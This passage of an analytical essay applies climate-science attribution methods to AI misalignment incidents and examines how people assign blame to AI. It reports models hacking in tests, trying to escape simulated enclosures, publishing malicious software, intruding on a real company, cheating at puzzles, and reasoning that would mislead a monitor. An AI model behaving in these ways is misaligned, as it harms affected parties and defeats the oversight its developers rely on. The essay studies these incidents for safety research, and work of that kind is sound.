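Anthropic ran eight models through the hacking exercise, and Mythos 5 acted harmfully in 82% of its 150 runs. Compared with Sonnet 5, which acted harmfully in 12% of runs, the probability ratio is 6.8 and the attributable fraction is 0.85. Compared with Opus 4.8, at 39%, the ratio is 2.1 and the fraction is 0.52. In a separate set of tasks that a model could complete only by breaking out of a simulated enclosure, Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, so replacing Mythos 5 with Sonnet 4.6 would have made escape attempts more common. Mythos 5.1 tried to escape in 0% of runs on the same tasks, which makes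 the ratio infinite when Mythos 5 is compared with it.

The choice of model matters just as much when researchers replay the real incidents. Anthropic put other models into three of the recorded transcripts just before the harmful action and checked whether they took that action on the next step. The rates below are approximate.

| Incident | Original model went ahead | Opus 5 went ahead | Mythos 5.1 went ahead | Fraction, against Opus 5 | Fraction, against Mythos 5.1 |
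| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 and the malicious software | 77% | 0% | 15% | 1 | 0.81 |
| Internal research model and its neighbours | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 25% | about 0 | about 0.75 |
| Opus 4.7 and the real company | 83% | 52% | 18% | 0.37 | 0.78 |

Using Opus 5 as the baseline attributes one incident entirely to the original model's character and another not at all. But the replays hold fixed everything that led up to the decision, and a newer model might never have reached that point. The newer model also reads another model's actions as if they were its own. Anthropic warns that a single replayed step is not a reliable guide to how the newer models would behave.

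The full simulations avoid that problem but have another. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so Anthropic thinks the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Even if the auditor inflated both rates, the ratio may be wrong, because a rate can't go above 100%. If the newer models act harmfully in 30% of runs, no model can have a ratio above 3.3. If a gentler test reduced every model's odds of acting harmfully by a factor of 100, the 80% would become 3.8%, the 30% would become 0.43%, and the ratio would rise from 2.7 to 9. Climate scientists seldom have this problem, because extreme weather is rare in both climates.

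The same inflation affects the probability of sufficiency. By the climate formula, the probability that using Mythos 5 was sufficient to cause harm in an otherwise harmless run is 0.71, compared with less than 0.01 for warming and the 2003 heatwave. Most of that difference arises because researchers designed the exercise to make harm likely.

### What each field can measure

An AI investigator can rerun the actual model with one sentence of its input changed, and a developer can train a second copy differently. Climate scientists can run comparable experiments only on simulations of the atmosphere. AI evidence about what a particular edit does in a particular situation can therefore be better than any evidence in climate science.

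Attributing an event to a general cause is much easier in climate science than in AI. Greenhouse gases are a single cause that can be measured in a standard unit, and every study uses the same measurements. Misalignment has no such unit, and the nearest thing in Anthropic's assessment is a 1-to-10 score for biased reasoning, which another AI model assigns.

Climate theory also predicts roughly how large an effect should be. Air holds about 7% more moisture per degree of warming, so a claim that one degree doubled a storm's rain would need a special explanation. No theory predicts how much a given flaw in training should raise the chance of an intrusion, so a surprising result about a model can't be checked this way.

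Anyone can download a century of temperatures for De Bilt, whereas AI companies own the records of their models' behaviour. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, but the four incidents involved seven runs.

The De Bilt record also begins before most of the warming. AI has no comparable period when models were as capable as they are now but their training lacked the suspected flaw. Older models are a poor substitute, because a model that didn't publish malicious software may have been unable to. To avoid this problem in its simulation of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic made the break-ins easy, so that the result would depend on willingness rather than skill. That method works for a simulation but can't be applied to a real incident.

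### Whether misalignment is only a name

Suppose an investigator says that Mythos 5 published malicious software because it was misaligned, and her evidence that it was misaligned is that it published the software. Molière mocked this kind of circular explanation with a doctor who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

If "misaligned" means only "inclined to do this sort of thing", the rate without misalignment is zero by definition, so the attributable fraction is always 1, whatever an experiment finds. Pielke similarly objects that climate change can't cause weather, but scientists can measure greenhouse gases without looking at floods. AI investigators also need a cause they can identify without looking at the incident.

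Training is the best candidate. Researchers had deliberately trained one version of Opus 4.8 to reward hack, and it carried out the simulated Hugging Face attack in 38% of runs. They knew how it differed from ordinary models before they ran the test, so it isn't circular to say that the training raised the rate from about zero to 38%. The ratio is technically infinite, but a model that did nothing wrong in 50 runs could still have a true rate of about 6%, which would make the ratio only about 6.

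One version of Mythos 5 received more alignment training than the released model and scored better on biased reasoning. This supports the same kind of claim, but slightly less strongly, because the extra training partly overlapped with the test. The training exercises rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and the test scenarios tempted models to get around obstacles to a narrow task. The improvement may therefore be narrower than the word "alignment" implies.

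Investigators can also avoid circular reasoning by predicting what the model will do in situations they haven't tried yet. A motive that explains only the incident it was inferred from is worthless. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often cheats at puzzles and is very hard to stop by changing its instructions. Most of the cheating disappears when it plays against a human. Investigators who had concluded that Gemini is a cheat would have predicted the wrong result. They would have predicted better with a narrower description, perhaps that it cheats when there is no opponent to treat unfairly.

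By this standard, the evidence that misalignment is one general trait is mixed. If one trait drove all these results, the models should rank in roughly the same order on each test, but they don't. Mythos 5 was by far the worst model in the hacking exercise, but Sonnet 4.6 was worse at staying inside its enclosure, and neither took part in the simulated Hugging Face attack. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning, yet it acted harmfully in only 21% of hacking runs. However, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on every one of these measures where the two differed, so better training seems to improve several things at once.

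Predictions answer the circularity objection only if a failed prediction counts against the hypothesis. The essay advises researchers to change their minds very little when a prediction about a motive turns out false, because the experiment was probably badly designed. That is sensible in a young field where most experiments have flaws, but if only successes count, no hypothesis about a model's motive can ever be rejected. The essay makes an exception for experiments with a positive control, meaning that researchers have already shown that the experiment detects the motive in a model known to have it. Investigators should run such controls before they begin on an incident, when they don't yet have a preferred answer.

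### How rare the behaviour is

The fraction of 0.63 applies to runs of one simulated exercise. Estimating how many real incidents a newer model would prevent also requires knowing how often models face an impossible task or unclear permission in ordinary use, which Anthropic says it doesn't know.

The base rate of intrusions depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. In its search for past intrusions, Anthropic ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, or about one in 120 million transcripts. But Anthropic had deliberately searched broadly, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. Its earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three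 incidents, or about one in 47,000. In AISI's exercise with Mythos 5, the rate was 9 in 43 runs, or about one in five.

A sceptic will quote the one in 120 million figure, and an alarmed reader will quote the one in five. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had an open connection, a strong reason to use it and no safeguards, but nobody has published that number.

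The number of incidents is also uncertain. Anthropic counts four separate runs of Opus 4.7 that attacked the same company as one incident. It also reports finding no other cases of similar or worse severity, so the total depends on its severity threshold.

The incidents people find are also a biased sample. Anthropic's first search missed the Opus 4.6 intrusion, which staff found while gathering transcripts for METR. A monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion too, because the model's reasoning was misleading. A model whose reasoning makes its actions look innocent is therefore less likely to end up in the sample, which is a serious flaw if the sample is meant for studying biased reasoning. The number of known incidents will also rise when companies search harder, even if models behave the same way. Missing data from earlier decades created the same kind of false trend at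 the Bikaner weather station.

Public databases can't fill the gap. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes the problems of running the database, which held more than 750 incidents drawn from over 3,000 outside reports when the paper was written. Its editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, so the database includes allegations and near harms such as self-driving cars running red lights.

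Entries in the database can represent very different amounts of harm. A translation program can make the same offensive mistake for thousands of people, and a disinformation campaign can last for years, with no obvious point at which one incident ends and the next begins. Reports of accidents involving the same model of self-driving car often lack the technical details needed to distinguish their causes, so some of the database's classifications include a rating of the annotator's confidence about the cause.

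Paeth and colleagues built the database to stop similar harms from recurring, and it suits that purpose. But it doesn't record the times an AI system did the same job without harming anyone, so it can't be used to calculate p1 or p0. Dividing this year's entries by last year's would give a number that looks like a probability ratio but mostly reflects changes in how much people use AI and how much journalists write about it.

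### Whom people blame

Even a well-defined fraction may not match how people ordinarily assign causes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated how far the AI and the user had each caused the loss, on separate scales from 0 to 100. The AI's average rating was 80 and the user's was 42.

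Participants also estimated how likely the loss would have been without the AI (16% on average) and without the user (38%). Since the loss did happen in the story, these estimates imply fractions of about 0.84 and 0.62, which add up to nearly 1.5. People evidently don't treat causes as shares of a fixed total, and the climate formula's fractions can also add up to more than 1.

Carro and Lagnado then varied the story:

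- When the user explicitly told the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the user as the greater cause, by 82 to 62.
- When the AI also chose the goal, because it wanted money to gain influence over society, its rating was 78, no different from when it had chosen only the method.
- When the roles were reversed and a human chose to hack the accounts after an AI had asked for money, the human averaged about 92 and the AI about 25.
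- When the story added a developer who had skipped security tests, the user's rating fell but the AI's hardly changed.

The second of these results matters most for incident investigations. Researchers work hard to find out whether a model was reckless or was seeking power, because the two need very different safeguards. The difference had almost no effect on how much these participants thought the AI had caused. The vignettes stated exactly what everyone did, so the experiments can't show how people respond to an investigation that leaves the motive uncertain.

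The problem is harder in court because an AI system can't be a defendant. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror gave it 65% for deleting the data without checking with anyone, and put no separate blame on the company.

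The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked for a new division of blame. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share moved to the victim or the user, not the company. Some of that shift is expected even if jurors keep the remaining parties in the same proportions. But in 26 of the 95 answers where this could be checked, the victim or user took more than that would explain. One juror had given the company 40%, the user 35%, the AI 15% and the victim 10%. Without the AI, the juror gave the company only 30% and the victim 25%.

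A published statement that misalignment accounts for 63% of an incident could easily mislead such a jury. Fractions of this kind for different causes needn't add up to 100%, but the shares on the jury's form must, and some jurors would read the 63% as the machine's share of the blame. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, warn that treating an AI system as responsible lets its designers and the institutions that use it escape responsibility. They still think the public's urge to blame the machine is informative. For example, someone who complains that the system overruled them has probably found a place where an organization gave it too much authority.

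Investigators could avoid much of the confusion by naming a human decision as the cause, such as Anthropic's decision to release the version of Mythos 5 without the early alignment exercises. The effect of that decision on the model's behaviour is a meaningful quantity, and measuring it would not imply that the model is to blame.

### Whether such a finding would persuade a sceptic

A sceptic can accept every ratio in this section and still deny that Mythos 5 was misaligned. The ratios only compare how often models act harmfully, and a model that is easily confused would produce the same ratios as one that doesn't care about the harm. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, every model that acted harmfully had expressed a belief that at least part of the situation was fake. The situation was fake, so the sceptic can say that Mythos 5 just noticed this sooner than other models.

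Anthropic's reply rests on the newer models' detailed results. A harmful run requires the model to conclude that it is in a simulation and then to act harmfully. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, which fits the sceptic's account. But they were also less likely to act harmfully once they had reached it. How often a model notices the simulation can't explain this second difference, which seems to reflect what the models are willing to do.

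*If we had a misalignment warning shot* accepts that doubt is reasonable, because many alarming cases have turned out to have ordinary explanations and sensational stories have made true ones harder to believe. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that a model was misaligned, and an experiment gives a result five times as likely if it was misaligned as if it was not. The sceptic should now think the chance is about 21%. A second independent result of the same strength would raise it to 57%, and a third to 87%. Three experiments on the same transcript, marked by the same AI grader, are not independent and should move the sceptic much less. Outside researchers who use their own graders could therefore add more evidence than another set of reruns by the company.

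Some critics expect that even proof would change nothing, because a company in a race won't withdraw its model. The essay argues that companies have many options short of withdrawal, such as stricter monitoring that makes the model less useful, or more staff and computing power for the safety team. It adds that a company in a race has its own reason to care, since a model that sabotages research slows the company down.

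Anthropic's response to its own findings is modest evidence for this view. It added the new scenarios to its tests before release, and it says it won't again trade alignment for convenience as it did with Mythos 5. These steps are easier than delaying a model, and Anthropic already took the risk seriously. A company that doesn't would be harder to influence. Sentences about climate change and heatwaves shifted belief by a few points and support for policy hardly at all. If people respond to AI findings the same way, a ratio in a newspaper won't put much pressure on such a company.
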